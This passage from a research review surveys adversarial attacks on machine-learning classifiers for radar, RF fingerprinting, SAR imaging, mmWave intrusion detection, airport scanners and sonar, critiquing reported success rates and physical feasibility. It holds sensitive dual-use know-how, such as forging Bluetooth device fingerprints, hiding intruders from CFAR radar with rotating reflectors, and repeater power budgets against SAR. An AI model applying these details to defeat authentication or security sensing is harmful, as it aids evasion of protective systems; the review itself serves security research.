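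Jammers can disguise their waveforms too. *Radar jamming waveform optimization method based on self adaption* adds a perturbation to a jamming signal so that the radar's network misclassifies the type of jamming, and reports that the jamming still works in simulation. Xing and colleagues, who attack the same kind of network, point out that an ordinary success rate also counts errors that noise alone would have caused. They report an "effective" success rate intended to exclude these errors, and it stays at exactly 100% over the whole range of simulated distortions. This suggests that the distortions were too mild to find the attack's limit.

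### What the disguise costs the radar

A radar that alters its own pulse also alters its own echoes. Suppose it adds a component orthogonal to the pulse, meaning that the two have zero correlation when aligned. A filter matched to the original pulse does not respond to this component at the peak, so the energy spent on it is wasted. If the total transmitted energy stays the same, the loss in decibels is

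$$10\log_{10}\left(1+10^{-\text{SPR}/10}\right)$$

At an SPR of 10 dB, the loss is 10 log₁₀ 1.1, or about 0.4 dB. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the echo's energy, so the radar loses 2.4% of its range. At 0 dB the loss is 3 dB, or 16% of the range.

Side lobes may be a bigger problem than the 0.4 dB loss. The component is orthogonal to the pulse only when the two are aligned. At other delays it can produce false peaks as high as 10 dB below the main one, which could hide a small target behind a large one. If the component resembles noise, the filter spreads it out, so the extra side lobes are typically lower. For example, a 50-microsecond chirp with a bandwidth of 40 MHz has a time-bandwidth product of 2,000, which puts the typical extra side lobe about 43 dB below the main peak. The radar could recover the 0.4 dB by matching its filter to the altered pulse, but the side lobes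 would still change.

Many radar amplifiers run at full power, where phase changes pass through more easily than amplitude changes. An attack for such a radar should optimise only the phase, which gives it about half as many variables to adjust as an attack that can set both I and Q in every sample.

### Fingerprinting LoRa devices

RF fingerprinting, which military users call specific emitter identification, identifies a transmitter by flaws in its hardware, such as small errors in the oscillator's frequency, a mismatch between the I and Q branches, and distortion in the amplifier. Civilian researchers want to use these flaws to authenticate cheap devices that cannot easily manage cryptographic keys.

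A group at the University of Liverpool tested such a system on LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard for sensors (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*). They used a software-defined radio to record 1,000 packets from each of ten devices in an office. They then trained a convolutional network and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which process a signal step by step. Every LoRa packet begins with eight identical chirps, and the networks took as input a spectrogram of these chirps, processed to remove the effect of the radio channel.

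At an SPR of 40 dB, FGSM made the convolutional network misidentify 92.7% of packets, and PGD made it misidentify 94.6%. Gaussian noise of the same power had almost no effect. The attacks became more effective when the researchers added noise to the recordings. PGD fooled the GRU on 42.2% of packets at a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 dB and on 91.3% at 20 dB. Noise at that level rarely caused errors by itself, so it must have moved packets closer to a decision boundary without pushing them across it.

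The follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives the attacker less information. It adds a second group of ten devices, recordings spread over five months and 36,000 training packets per device. All three networks identified more than 92% of packets correctly on different days. FGSM fooled the convolutional network on 87.2% of packets and PGD on 96.2%. The paper gives an SPR of 54 dB for both results, but it also reports a lower error rate, 94.8%, for PGD at 30 dB, where the perturbation is 250 times as strong. One of the levels may be a misprint.

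The more realistic experiments use a universal perturbation. Its success rate levels off at 90% as its strength increases. At that point the network attributes every packet to the same device, which is correct for a tenth of the packets because there are ten devices.

Attacks worked best when the surrogate's design was similar to the target's. Perturbations computed on an LSTM fooled a GRU on 90% of packets, while the worst pairing, from a small LSTM to a small convolutional network, had a success rate of 49.4%. Perturbations computed on one day's recordings still worked on recordings made months later. They were only modestly less effective against devices the attacker had never recorded.

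The researchers then considered timing, because an attacker has to notice a packet before disturbing it. They assumed that the attacker uses the first two chirps to synchronise and needs up to another millisecond to respond. A chirp lasts about a millisecond with these settings, so the attacker can perturb five or six of the eight. This late but aligned perturbation was less effective than perturbing all eight chirps and more effective than transmitting continuously without synchronisation. The difference shrank as the perturbation's power increased.

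The best-known result comes from a test that combined all these handicaps. The attacker trained a GRU on the first group of devices, and the victim used a convolutional network trained on the second. At an SPR of 18 dB, the late universal perturbation fooled the victim on 81.7% of packets (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%), far more than noise of equal power.

### What the LoRa tests transmitted

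The LoRa devices transmitted only clean packets. Software computed the perturbations, simulated the delays and added the results to the processed spectrograms. Both Liverpool studies are therefore digital-input tests on real recordings, and the 2025 paper describes its attacks as digital.

The SPR of 18 dB for the 81.7% result compares the power of two spectrograms, so it does not determine how strong a transmitter the attacker would need. A transmitted perturbation would also have to pass through the receiver's synchronisation, frequency correction and channel removal, and there may be no radio signal that produces the computed pattern after these steps.

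The paper also overstates how little the attacker knows when it says the attacker has almost no prior knowledge of the victim. The attacker does not know the victim's network or devices, but converts packets to spectrograms exactly as the victim does. The same model of receiver recorded both the attacker's and the victim's devices, in the same kind of setting. The victim's devices were all one type of board, and so were half of the attacker's. Restuccia and colleagues' hardware test remains better evidence about transmission.

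### Misclassification and impersonation

A perturbation that makes a classifier misidentify a legitimate device can lock that device out. To gain access, an attacker must impersonate a legitimate device by making transmissions that carry the attacker's own data pass as that device's. A targeted perturbation of another sender's packet does not achieve this, because the packet still carries that sender's message.

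Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, demonstrate impersonation over the air. Earlier attackers mostly either replayed recorded signals, which added the replaying radio's own flaws, or trained generators with access to the victim's classifier. Albousayri and Hamdaoui instead measure the target radio's flaws and build them into a new signal. They test the method on Bluetooth Low Energy, whose modulation has a simple mathematical description. They represent the flaws with eight numbers, which include the errors in carrier frequency and phase, the mismatch between I and Q, and the constant offset in each.

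A neural network estimates these eight numbers from the phase of a captured signal. Nobody knows their true values, so the training uses reconstruction instead. A demodulator extracts the bits *d* from the captured signal *x*, and a modulator sends the same bits through the estimated flaws. Training minimises the difference between the reconstruction and the original:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\big\|\text{Mod}\big(d,\,\text{HWE}(\angle x;\Phi)\big)-x\big\|$$

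HWE is the estimator, *Φ* its weights and ∠*x* the phase of the signal. A second term, which fades during training, also makes the phases agree. Albousayri and Hamdaoui call the method unsupervised because it needs no labels for the flaws. Once the attacker has the estimates, it can put any message through the same modulator.

The basic version, HWE, does not use a classifier, so its output is closer to forgery than to an adversarial perturbation. A refined version, HWE+, adds a small PGD perturbation computed on a surrogate.

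The testbed had 31 boards of the same model and two software-defined radios, one for the victim and one for the attacker. In a test with 12 enrolled devices, where the forged signals were fed directly into the victim's network, more than 97% passed as the chosen target, even when the attacker had no access to the victim's receiver or classifier. Guessing would succeed 8% of the time. At the same small amplitude limit, PGD without the estimated flaws barely beat guessing. With a limit five times as large, it succeeded 63% of the time, but only when the attacker had full access to the victim, and 14.63% of the bits were wrong. Albousayri and Hamdaoui chose the refinement in HWE+ so that it would not increase bit errors, but they do not report bit error rates for signals received over the air.

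Success fell as the number of devices grew, because more of them had similar flaws. With all 31 enrolled, the two versions succeeded between 39.6% and 50.3% of the time, far above the 3% expected from guessing. They also kept most of their effect when the victim's network examined a part of the frame that the attacker had not used for its estimates.

In the hardware test, the attacker's radio sent the forged signals by cable, across 1.5 metres of open air, around a metal plate and across 7 metres of a room with many echoes. Success declined as the signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 38 dB by cable to between 9 and 13 dB at 7 metres. Transmission also added distortion, including a frequency error of 870 Hz, only 0.4 parts per million of the carrier. Correcting for the distortion improved success by up to 20% and brought the results close to those for direct injection. However, the distortion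 includes the effects of the victim's receiver, and the paper does not explain how an attacker without access to that receiver would measure it, so the uncorrected results are the safer guide to what such an attacker could do.

The attacker needs to know the modulation and record the target with its own receiver. The refined version also requires labelled recordings of the other enrolled devices to train the surrogate. In these experiments the attacker had 2,000 training frames per device. A sensor that transmits every few seconds would supply that many within hours, but collecting them from a radio that rarely transmits would take longer.

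Forgery was hardest against classifiers that used the phase derivative, the change in phase from one sample to the next. These classifiers were also the best at recognizing genuine devices when the location or channel changed. Classifiers that used raw I/Q samples were among the easiest to fool.

### Hiding a fingerprint

A transmitter may also want to hide its identity from an eavesdropper while remaining recognisable to its partner. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) studies this situation with recordings from 30 WiFi transmitters, five of them trusted. The partner and the eavesdropper each decide only whether a signal comes from a trusted device. The transmitter adds to its preamble an FGSM or PGD perturbation computed on its partner's network. The partner removes the perturbation with an autoencoder, a network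 trained to restore the clean signal. The eavesdropper has a different network and no autoencoder.

Without a perturbation, both listeners were right about 88% of the time. Strong perturbations cut the accuracy of an unsuspecting eavesdropper to as low as 30% with FGSM and 20% with PGD. Yuan and Sahay then gave the eavesdropper a spectrogram instead of raw I/Q samples. The perturbations lay mainly in the highest or lowest frequencies, depending on the norm that limited them, while the spectrogram network relied mainly on the middle frequencies. Their theorem bounds the disturbance in the middle band, and this bound shrinks rapidly as the gap between the perturbation's frequencies and the middle band widens. The theorem assumes that this gap exists, which they checked only for these perturbations.

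With the spectrogram, accuracy against strong perturbations levelled off near 80% when the eavesdropper's network and the partner's had different architectures. When the architectures differed only in the input layer, PGD reduced accuracy to 60%. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about three quarters of the test signals belong to one class, so a network that always chose that class would be right about 75% of the time, only slightly less than the 80%.

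When the transmitter knew the eavesdropper's network and computed the perturbation on the spectrogram, stronger perturbations reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to a low level. So the side that knows the other's latest design has the advantage. Yuan and Sahay did not test the most plausible case, in which the transmitter suspects that the eavesdropper uses a spectrogram but has to train its own surrogate.

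Yuan and Sahay did not transmit these perturbations, and they simulated the eavesdropper. They argue that the message stays intact because only the preamble changes, but they did not measure bit errors. A WiFi receiver uses the preamble to estimate the channel and then corrects the message with that estimate, so a perturbed preamble could still cause bit errors.

They also state that nobody can mimic a transmitter's fingerprint because its hardware defects are too hard to replicate. Albousayri and Hamdaoui's over-the-air results contradict this, at least for cheap Bluetooth boards. A radio that can imitate another's defects can presumably also disguise its own by varying them at random. Yuan and Sahay cite an earlier WiFi method of this kind, which gives each subcarrier a random phase and works without a model of the eavesdropper's network.

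### From cheap radios to military radars

Civilian experiments use boards that are easy to buy in quantity, but an attacker cannot buy copies of an opponent's radar and may have recorded it only from a distance, through different receivers and in bad weather. The recordings in the 2023 Liverpool study had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 70 dB, far higher than an intercept receiver is likely to get from a distant radar.

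Albousayri and Hamdaoui's eight numbers do not include amplifier distortion, which matters little for Bluetooth's constant-amplitude signal. But much of a high-power radar's fingerprint may come from its amplifier, especially at the edges of each pulse. In an array with hundreds of amplifiers, the fingerprint may also change with the direction of the beam. A forger would need a more detailed model and a transmitter whose own flaws are small enough to correct.

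Timing is also harder for a third party. The millisecond of delay in the LoRa experiment is 20 times as long as a 50-microsecond radar pulse, so an attacker with that delay would have to predict the next pulse from the previous ones. An operator who disguises their own radar avoids this problem and has time to study the radar's flaws, but does not know the enemy's classifier.

The closest public data are in *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a dataset by University College London, the Alan Turing Institute and the British defence laboratory Dstl. It contains radar-like pulses that 12 software-defined radios sent over the air to four synchronised receiver channels. The researchers recorded a baseline session, repeated it the next day, and heated or cooled the transmitters for a third. These recordings allow tests of whether a fingerprint, or an attack on one, survives a change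 of channel, day or temperature. However, the transmitters are laboratory radios, so the dataset cannot establish how a high-power radar's fingerprint behaves.

The basic weakness probably carries over to military emitter identification, because it comes from neural networks relying on very small differences between signals, but the success rates do not. The forgery results are a stronger warning for military emitters than the 81.7% from LoRa because the forgeries worked through a real transmitter and receiver, although only at distances up to 7 metres and against a known, simple waveform.

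## Measured radar experiments

Computed signals have fooled drone detectors and fingerprint classifiers through real antennas, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment on a SAR classifier. Lemeire and colleagues report that all attacks on SAR target recognition so far have been simulated, with no tests on the ground or in flight. As of October 2026, no published test with an aircraft, a drone, a turntable or an anechoic chamber (a room lined with absorbing material) appears to contradict them. This finding is provisional because a test in a specialised Chinese journal would be easy to miss, and armed forces would probably keep their tests secret.

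The Chinese-language work that is easy to find is at the same stage. In *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024) call attacks such as SMGAA and OTSA "pseudo-physical" because they apply a scattering model to the finished image rather than to the process that forms it. In the survey's example, apparently a simulation, adding a corner reflector to a T-72 tank fooled a classifier in 12.2% of cases, and changing the roughness of the reflector's surface raised this to 85.6%. The result therefore depends heavily on surface roughness, which someone would have to measure on a real reflector.

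Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, in *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, add a jammer's signal to the vehicle's echo and form a new image from the sum. They simulate both the echoes and the jammer, and report an average fooling rate of 90.9% over six networks. *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* also uses simulated echoes and reports 35.8% over ten networks. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) shows that detectors miss objects and raise false alarms, but these results come from altered images.

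### Early attacks on car radars

Hardware experiments are much easier with millimetre-wave radars, which are cheap and work over short distances. TileMask, a 2023 attack by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, uses 3D-printed reflective pieces to mislead a neural network that detects objects in a car's radar data. *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection* (2025), by Akinwale, Gao and colleagues, says TileMask can make an autonomous car ignore a real object or react to one that does not exist. Of the radar experiments here, TileMask is the most similar to the proposed reflector attacks on SAR, because it uses passive objects to change the echo and fool a learned model.

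MetaWave, by Chen, Li and colleagues, uses tags containing metamaterials, artificial structures that change how waves reflect. The tags produce false reflections, so the radar's measurements are wrong before they reach a classifier. Other attackers have used transceivers to send false echoes back to a radar. Akinwale and colleagues note that these echoes can create false objects but generally cannot hide real ones, which fits the earlier calculation that cancelling an echo takes far more precision than adding one.

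### Rotating corner reflectors

Akinwale and colleagues, who work at the University of Texas at Arlington, Arizona State University and the University of Michigan-Dearborn, built an attack called mmVeil for less than 100 dollars. It hides an intruder from a radar that guards a site. The radar sorts echoes into a grid of cells by distance and speed, then applies a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) rule to decide which cells contain an object. CFAR compares each cell with a ring of reference cells around it, so that the threshold rises where the background is noisy:

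$$T = N\left(P_{\text{fa}}^{-1/N}-1\right)\bar I$$

*N* is the number of reference cells, *Ī* their average intensity and *P*_fa the accepted chance of a false alarm per cell. In the experiment, the ring has 56 reference cells and *P*_fa is 1 in 100,000, so the threshold is about 12.8 times their average intensity, or 0.228 times their total intensity. Five equally strong reflectors in the ring therefore hide a sixth, because they raise the threshold to 1.14 times its intensity, while four would raise it to only 0.91 times.

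mmVeil mounts the reflectors in a circle on the intruder, and a motor turns the circle. At any moment, the reflectors have slightly different distances and speeds, so they fall into different cells and can hide both the intruder and one another. Each reflector consists of eight small corner reflectors facing different ways, which keeps its echo steady as it turns. The attacker needs to know the radar's position, resolution and CFAR settings to choose the number of reflectors, the radius and the rotation speed. Unlike a jammer, mmVeil does not have to synchronise with the radar.

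For the main test, Akinwale and colleagues put 15 reflectors on a robot in a circle with a radius of 0.73 metres. The robot drove towards a 61 GHz radar in an empty car park, from 15 metres away to 10 metres, and the motor changed speed every 0.3 metres. A frame counted as a success only if the radar detected no moving object. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Intruder and place | Frames with no detection |
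| --- | --- |
| Robot, car park | 44.2% |
| Robot, narrow corridor | 34.0% |
| Person, car park | 14.8% |
| Person with absorbing foam on the chest, car park | 39.3% |

Without the reflectors, the radar detected the robot in every frame. Small errors in the robot's speed hardly mattered. However, the radar recorded 40 frames per second, so even in the attack's best case it still detected something about 22 times per second. A guard system that raises an alarm after a few detections would catch the intruder. Akinwale and colleagues also do not report testing the foam alone, so it is unclear how much the reflectors contributed to the 39.3%.

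mmVeil's attack depends on the radar's settings, and for some combinations of distance and speed resolution, the search found no arrangement of reflectors that worked. Replacing the average in the CFAR rule with the median nearly eliminated the effect, because the reflectors fill only a few of the reference cells. The intruder also remained easy to see in the radar's map of distance and speed. mmVeil exploits a fixed rule for setting the detection threshold, so its success rates are not evidence about neural networks.

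### Changing a near-field image

*Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) studies the type of scanner that checks airport passengers for hidden weapons. The test scanner moves a small 76–81 GHz radar over a 25 by 25 cm square, stops at 31,250 positions and combines the echoes as a SAR does. The object is 23 cm away. A second radar near the object sends a copy of the scanner's chirp into the scanner's receiver, shifted in frequency so that it seems to come from the object's distance.

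At each position, the attacker multiplies this chirp by a complex number, which sets its strength and phase. The attack looks for the set of numbers **w** that makes the reconstructed image *α̂* resemble an image of the attacker's choice:

$$\min_{\mathbf w}\;\big\|\hat\alpha(\mathbf w)-\alpha_{\text{chosen}}\big\|^2+\lambda\|\mathbf w\|^2$$

The chosen image is either blank, which hides the object, or shows a different object. The second term limits the attack's power. This is a white-box attack on image reconstruction, in which the attacker knows the scanner's positions, timing, waveform and received signal.

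Dorje and colleagues recorded clean echoes from more than ten objects, along with about 40,000 attack waveforms. To obtain an attack waveform, they scanned once with a second radar off and once with it on, then subtracted the first scan from the other. Many attempts failed because the two radars were hard to synchronise, so the researchers computed the optimised attacks and the resulting images in software. The experiment confirms that a second radar can insert a false echo into the receiver, but that radar never transmitted a complete optimised attack.

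The tests covered ten reconstruction algorithms, five classical and five based on deep learning. In the table, power is relative to the scanner's own signal. The last column is the structural similarity to the attacker's chosen image, where 1 means identical.

| Goal | Algorithms | Relative power | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the object | Classical | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Hide the object | Learned | 4.6 | 0.57 |
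| Replace the object | Classical | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Replace the object | Learned | 1.5 | 0.83 |

The learned algorithms may be more robust, as Dorje and colleagues conclude, but three of the five could process only simulated data, so the two groups did not face the same test. Random weights also produced images unlike the original, though at ten times the scanner's power. A control using random weights at a power ratio of 0.23 would show how much the optimisation contributes. The power ratios also do not determine how strong a transmitter the attacker needs, because the model adds the attack signal at the receiver without any transmission loss.

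The researchers suggest that an attacker could rehearse on an identical scanner. This might work for a suitcase but hardly for a person, because breathing moves the chest by several millimetres. At 77 GHz, a movement of 0.32 mm towards the scanner changes the echo's phase by 60 degrees, enough that a cancelling signal no longer weakens it.

The study did not run a classifier on the images, so it does not measure how often an automatic weapon detector would fail. The setup also gives the attacker advantages that an airborne SAR would not. The scanner follows a fixed grid, the object stays still and a scan can take hours, whereas an attacker on the ground has one pass and does not know the aircraft's exact path in advance.

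### Metasurfaces against real SAR

Engineers have built and measured several of the surfaces assumed in simulated attacks on SAR. In *Time-Modulated Metasurface-Assisted Moving Target Jamming for Synthetic Aperture Radar*, Ding, Mu and colleagues built a surface that changes the phase of its reflection over time, and measured it for waves arriving head-on and at an angle. These measurements confirm that the component works, but they alone do not establish what a flying radar would record.

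*A Broadband Information Metasurface-Assisted Target Jamming System for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2024), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a panel of 900 elements with a switchable diode in each. Its signal model assumes that switching reverses the phase completely, by 180 degrees. The paper gives the elements' phase difference as 90 degrees, however, and the measured phase of the panel varied over a range of 125 degrees. If a surface spends equal time in two states with a phase difference *φ*, the amplitudes of the original echo and of each of the two strongest copies, relative to an unswitched surface, are

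$$\cos(\varphi/2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{2}{\pi}\sin(\varphi/2)$$

At 125 degrees, the original echo keeps 46% of its amplitude instead of vanishing, and each copy has 56%. At 90 degrees, the original keeps 71% and each copy has 45%, so the original is stronger than either copy. A real panel may therefore add false targets without removing the true one.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences team also simulated a satellite radar. In the simulation, changes within microseconds blurred a point in both directions. The team also used satellite data of an ARJ21 airliner and reports flight experiments with an airborne SAR and a Volkswagen sedan. The reported results are hidden and false targets in the image, not changes in a classifier's answers.

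*Broadband Flexible Metasurface for SAR Imaging Cloaking* (2025), from a team led by Zhejiang University, describes the simplest flight experiment. The metasurface is a soft, non-switching sheet of sponge and resistive ink that absorbs radar waves. It is designed to reflect less than about 3% of the power between 8 and 12 GHz. The team first measured it in an anechoic chamber. A drone carrying a 9.6 GHz SAR then flew the same route twice over three corner reflectors on an asphalt road. On the second flight, the sheet covered one of the reflectors, which appeared much darker in the image.

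An uncovered reflector provided a reference in both images, but the team reports only a similarity score, not the change in brightness in decibels. The team did not test a classifier, and the design did not depend on one. The result confirms that a passive object on the ground can change a real SAR image in a planned way. However, the bright reflector was an easier target than a vehicle, which has many weaker scattering centres. The sheet would have to cover the right ones.

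### What changes at long range

These experiments differ from a military radar more in distance, transmit power and the time over which the radar combines echoes than in bandwidth. The intrusion radar's 500 MHz bandwidth gives range cells of 30 cm, the same as MSTAR's resolution, and the drone's SAR used 1.8 GHz.

For reflectors, distance matters surprisingly little. Moving from 15 metres to 5 km weakens an echo by about 100 dB, but the vehicle and its reflectors keep the same relative brightness as long as both remain above the noise. A repeater has to match the power that the vehicle scatters back, so its own power multiplied by its antenna gain must equal

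$$P_jG_j=\frac{P_tG_t\,\sigma}{4\pi R^2}$$

where *P*_t and *G*_t are the radar's power and antenna gain, *σ* is the vehicle's radar cross-section and *R* the distance. Take an illustrative radar with a peak power of 1 kilowatt and an antenna gain of 1,000, and a vehicle of 10 m² at 5 km. The repeater then needs only 32 milliwatts. For comparison, Akinwale and colleagues cite American rules that allow short-range radars up to 10 watts in the 61–61.5 GHz band.

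The 32-milliwatt figure assumes that the repeater copies the radar's pulse accurately. The processing gain of a matching echo over unrelated signals is roughly the pulse's time-bandwidth product multiplied by the number of pulses. With 20-microsecond pulses, a bandwidth of 500 MHz and 3,000 pulses, the gain is 10,000 × 3,000, or 75 dB. Noise would have to be transmitted at almost a megawatt to appear as strong in the image as the repeater's signal.

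The intrusion radar also has a large gain, about 62 dB by the same calculation, but it collects its echoes within about 20 milliseconds. An aircraft 5 km away flying at 50 metres per second needs about 5 seconds to cover MSTAR's 2.9 degrees. A fixed reflector stays coherent for that long, but mmVeil's reflectors could turn several times in that time and would blur.

A transmitter that generates its own waveform would need a very accurate clock. In this geometry, a frequency error of 0.2 Hz, or 2 parts in 100 billion at 9.6 GHz, moves a false point by one 30 cm cell. A repeater is less sensitive to clock error because it can use the same oscillator to record the pulse and send it back.

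A military radar can also change its waveform from pulse to pulse. A reflector returns whatever signal arrives, and a repeater can copy each new pulse, but an attack signal computed in advance no longer matches the radar's waveform and may lose most of the processing gain. A changing chirp rate would also smear the false points created by a metasurface that switches within the pulse, unless the surface adapts.

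Fixed reflectors and absorbers are the most plausible candidates for a first field test, because engineers can already build them and the drone experiment shows that an absorber's effect survives real SAR processing. TileMask adds evidence that passive shapes can mislead a learned radar detector at short range. Nobody appears to have used a SAR classifier to compute an arrangement of reflectors or absorbers, mounted it on a vehicle, imaged the vehicle with a real radar and then given the unedited image to a classifier. A turntable in an anechoic chamber would be enough for a first attempt if the experimenters also tried the same reflectors in random positions.

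## Evidence on sonar and other acoustic classifiers

There is less evidence on sonar than on radar. Aubard and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2024 and counted four papers on adversarial methods for sonar. Only two describe attacks on classifiers, one on networks that identify ships by their noise and the other on a network that labels side-scan images of the seabed. Both attacks were tested on digital inputs. The other two papers use perturbations to train better object detectors.

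### Ship-noise classifiers

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, describe their attack on passive sonar as the first in this area, and it still seems to be the only published one. They used recordings from ShipsEar and the larger DeepShip, which contains 47 hours of recordings of 265 cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs (*Guiding the underwater acoustic target recognition with interpretable contrastive learning*, 2024). They cut the recordings into five-second segments and turned each into a Mel-spectrogram with 512 time steps and 128 frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing.

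Feng and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet169, and two transformers, STM and UATRT. Without an attack, all four correctly classified more than 90% of the ShipsEar segments, which had been merged into four groups of vessels plus background noise. The attacks used FGSM and PGD to change the stored spectrograms, and assumed full knowledge of the network. The table gives the accuracy on ShipsEar under PGD for three limits *α* on the change to each spectrogram value.

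| Network | Spread (standard deviation) of input values | *α* = 0.01 | *α* = 0.02 | *α* = 0.06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 1 | 83.8% | 53.6% | 6.9% |
| DenseNet169 | 1 | 53.1% | 12.0% | 2.8% |
| STM | 0.5 | 23.3% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| UATRT | 0.5 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

The paper does not give fooling rates, but its table can be used to calculate a minimum. If a network is right on 90% of segments before the attack and 8.1% afterwards, the attack turned at least 91% of its correct answers into errors. For ResNet18 at the smallest limit, the same calculation gives at least 7%. On DeepShip, PGD reduced the accuracy of three of the four networks to nearly zero.

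Feng and colleagues conclude that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks to small perturbations, but the transformers' input values had half the spread, so the same *α* was twice as large relative to the input. A fairer comparison uses an *α* of 0.01 for the transformers and 0.02 for the convolutional networks. At those values, DenseNet169 (12.0%) does about as badly as UATRT (8.1%) and worse than STM. This difference in scale could also explain their finding that normalising the input to a spread of 1 instead of 0.5 makes networks more robust.

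STM's accuracy levels off near 20%, which is what a network would score on five classes of similar size if it always gave the same answer. STM may therefore have stopped distinguishing between the classes. Feng and colleagues report no control with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy depends on the computed pattern.

For PGD, the reported signal-to-perturbation ratios on ShipsEar range from about 22–24 dB at the smallest perturbation limit to 16–19 dB at the largest. These figures should be read with caution. FGSM changes every value by exactly *α*, so raising *α* from 0.01 to 0.06 should lower the ratio by 20 log₁₀ 6, or 15.6 dB, but the paper's FGSM figures fall by only 7 to 8.4 dB. The ratios also compare spectrogram values rather than the power of sounds in water. Feng and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible to human hearing based on these ratios,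 without reporting a listening test.

The networks withstood weak perturbations better when their input was mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC), which summarise the shape of the spectrum in each time step. At the largest perturbation limit, accuracy still fell below 20% for the convolutional networks and below 30% for the transformers. As with the cadence-velocity diagram for radar, part of the advantage may come from a different numerical scale.

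Under attack, the classifiers often mistook one class for a similar one. For example, they labelled many tankers as cargo ships. That error would matter little to a navy looking for warships, but neither dataset contains warships.

The networks' high accuracy before the attack is doubtful. Feng and colleagues put 70% of the five-second segments into the training set and the rest into the test set, but they don't say whether they kept segments from the same recording together. *DEMONet* (2024) notes that most earlier studies of underwater recognition did not disclose how they divided their data. According to *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025), classifiers can be almost perfect when training and test recordings share the same conditions, but lose ten percentage points or more when the distance to the hydrophone or the shape of the seabed changes.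 A classifier that had learned to cope with such changes might respond quite differently to PGD.

### Side-scan images and the Lambertian model

Side-scan sonar produces an image, so an attacker could use the methods made for photographs. *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023) objects that these ignore how a sonar image forms, and proposes the Lambertian Adversarial Sonar Attack (LASA) instead. A Lambertian surface is a rough one that scatters sound in all directions, and its brightness depends on the angle at which the sound arrives. A common version of the model for side-scan sonar is

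$$I = K\,\Phi\,R\,\cos\theta$$

where *I* is the brightness of a patch of seabed, *Φ* the intensity of the sound that reaches it, *R* its reflectivity, *θ* the angle between the incoming sound and a line perpendicular to the surface, and *K* a constant.

LASA splits the image into three parameters of this kind, changes them to raise the classifier's loss, and multiplies them together again to get the altered image. The chain rule converts the gradient for each pixel into a gradient for each parameter. For the reflectivity, for example, it gives

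$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,K\,\Phi\cos\theta$$

In an acoustic shadow, *Φ* is close to zero, so changing the reflectivity there has almost no effect. The SAR attack SMGAA lacks this constraint and puts bright points where no radar pulse arrives.

The attacked classifier was a ResNet-101 trained on a purpose-built set of side-scan sonar images in three categories. A single step of LASA cut its accuracy to 7.3%, and the repeated version cut it to zero. Random guessing would give about 33%. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label 97% of the time, though each image had only two possible wrong labels. Training on images generated by LASA made the classifier more robust.

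The reflection model makes the changes look more like sonar data, but a physical attacker could control only some of its variables. A coating on a mine could change *R*, and burying or reshaping the mine could change *θ*. *Φ* depends on the sonar and its position, which the attacker does not control. An attack that alters *Φ* freely can brighten any pixel, even one in a shadow. The slopes of neighbouring patches also constrain each other, because the patches must form one surface. To be physically realizable, the attack would have to hold *Φ* fixed, limit *R* to values that available materials can produce, and derive every angle from a single shape. It would also have to work when the sonar passes on a different course, which moves the shadows.

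An attacker could also use a repeater to create false echoes, which are easier to place accurately in sonar than in radar because sound travels more slowly than radio waves. A 0.2-millisecond delay misplaces a false echo by 15 cm in water, the same error that a one-nanosecond delay causes in radar. No published study seems to have used a repeater against a side-scan classifier.

The two papers on object detectors deal with faults and noise more than with deliberate attacks. *ROSAR* (2024), by Aubard's group, was prompted by a mission in which wind lifted the sonar out of the water, leaving black lines in the image, and the detector missed a wall. ROSAR uses PGD to find similar patterns that make the detector fail, then retrains it on them, which improved robustness by up to 1.85%. *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (2020) trains a detector on deliberately difficult noise. Aubard and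 colleagues report that this raised its mean average precision by 8.9%. Neither gain is evidence that the detectors can resist an adaptive attack.

### What the sea does to a perturbation

Sound from a ship reaches a hydrophone directly and by reflection from the surface and the seabed. If a reflected path is 15 metres longer than the direct one and sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, the echo arrives 10 milliseconds late. That delay is ten full cycles at 1,000 Hz, so the two arrivals reinforce each other if the reflection has not altered the phase. At 1,050 Hz the delay is ten and a half cycles, and they partly cancel. If the echo has half the amplitude of the direct sound, the level at 1,000 Hz is 9.5 dB above the level at 1,050 Hz. A reflection from the surface reverses the phase, so the cancellation occurs at 1,000 Hz and the reinforcement at 1,050 Hz.

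The interference pattern also changes over time. A moving ship can change the path difference by 75 cm within seconds, which is enough to turn reinforcement at 1 kHz into cancellation. A perturbation that raises one frequency band and lowers the next will therefore arrive with a different spectral shape.

Echoes in shallow water can be spread over more than 100 milliseconds, according to the review of the underwater channel in *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026). One time step in Feng and colleagues' spectrograms lasts about 10 milliseconds, so such echoes would smear each step of the perturbation over ten others.

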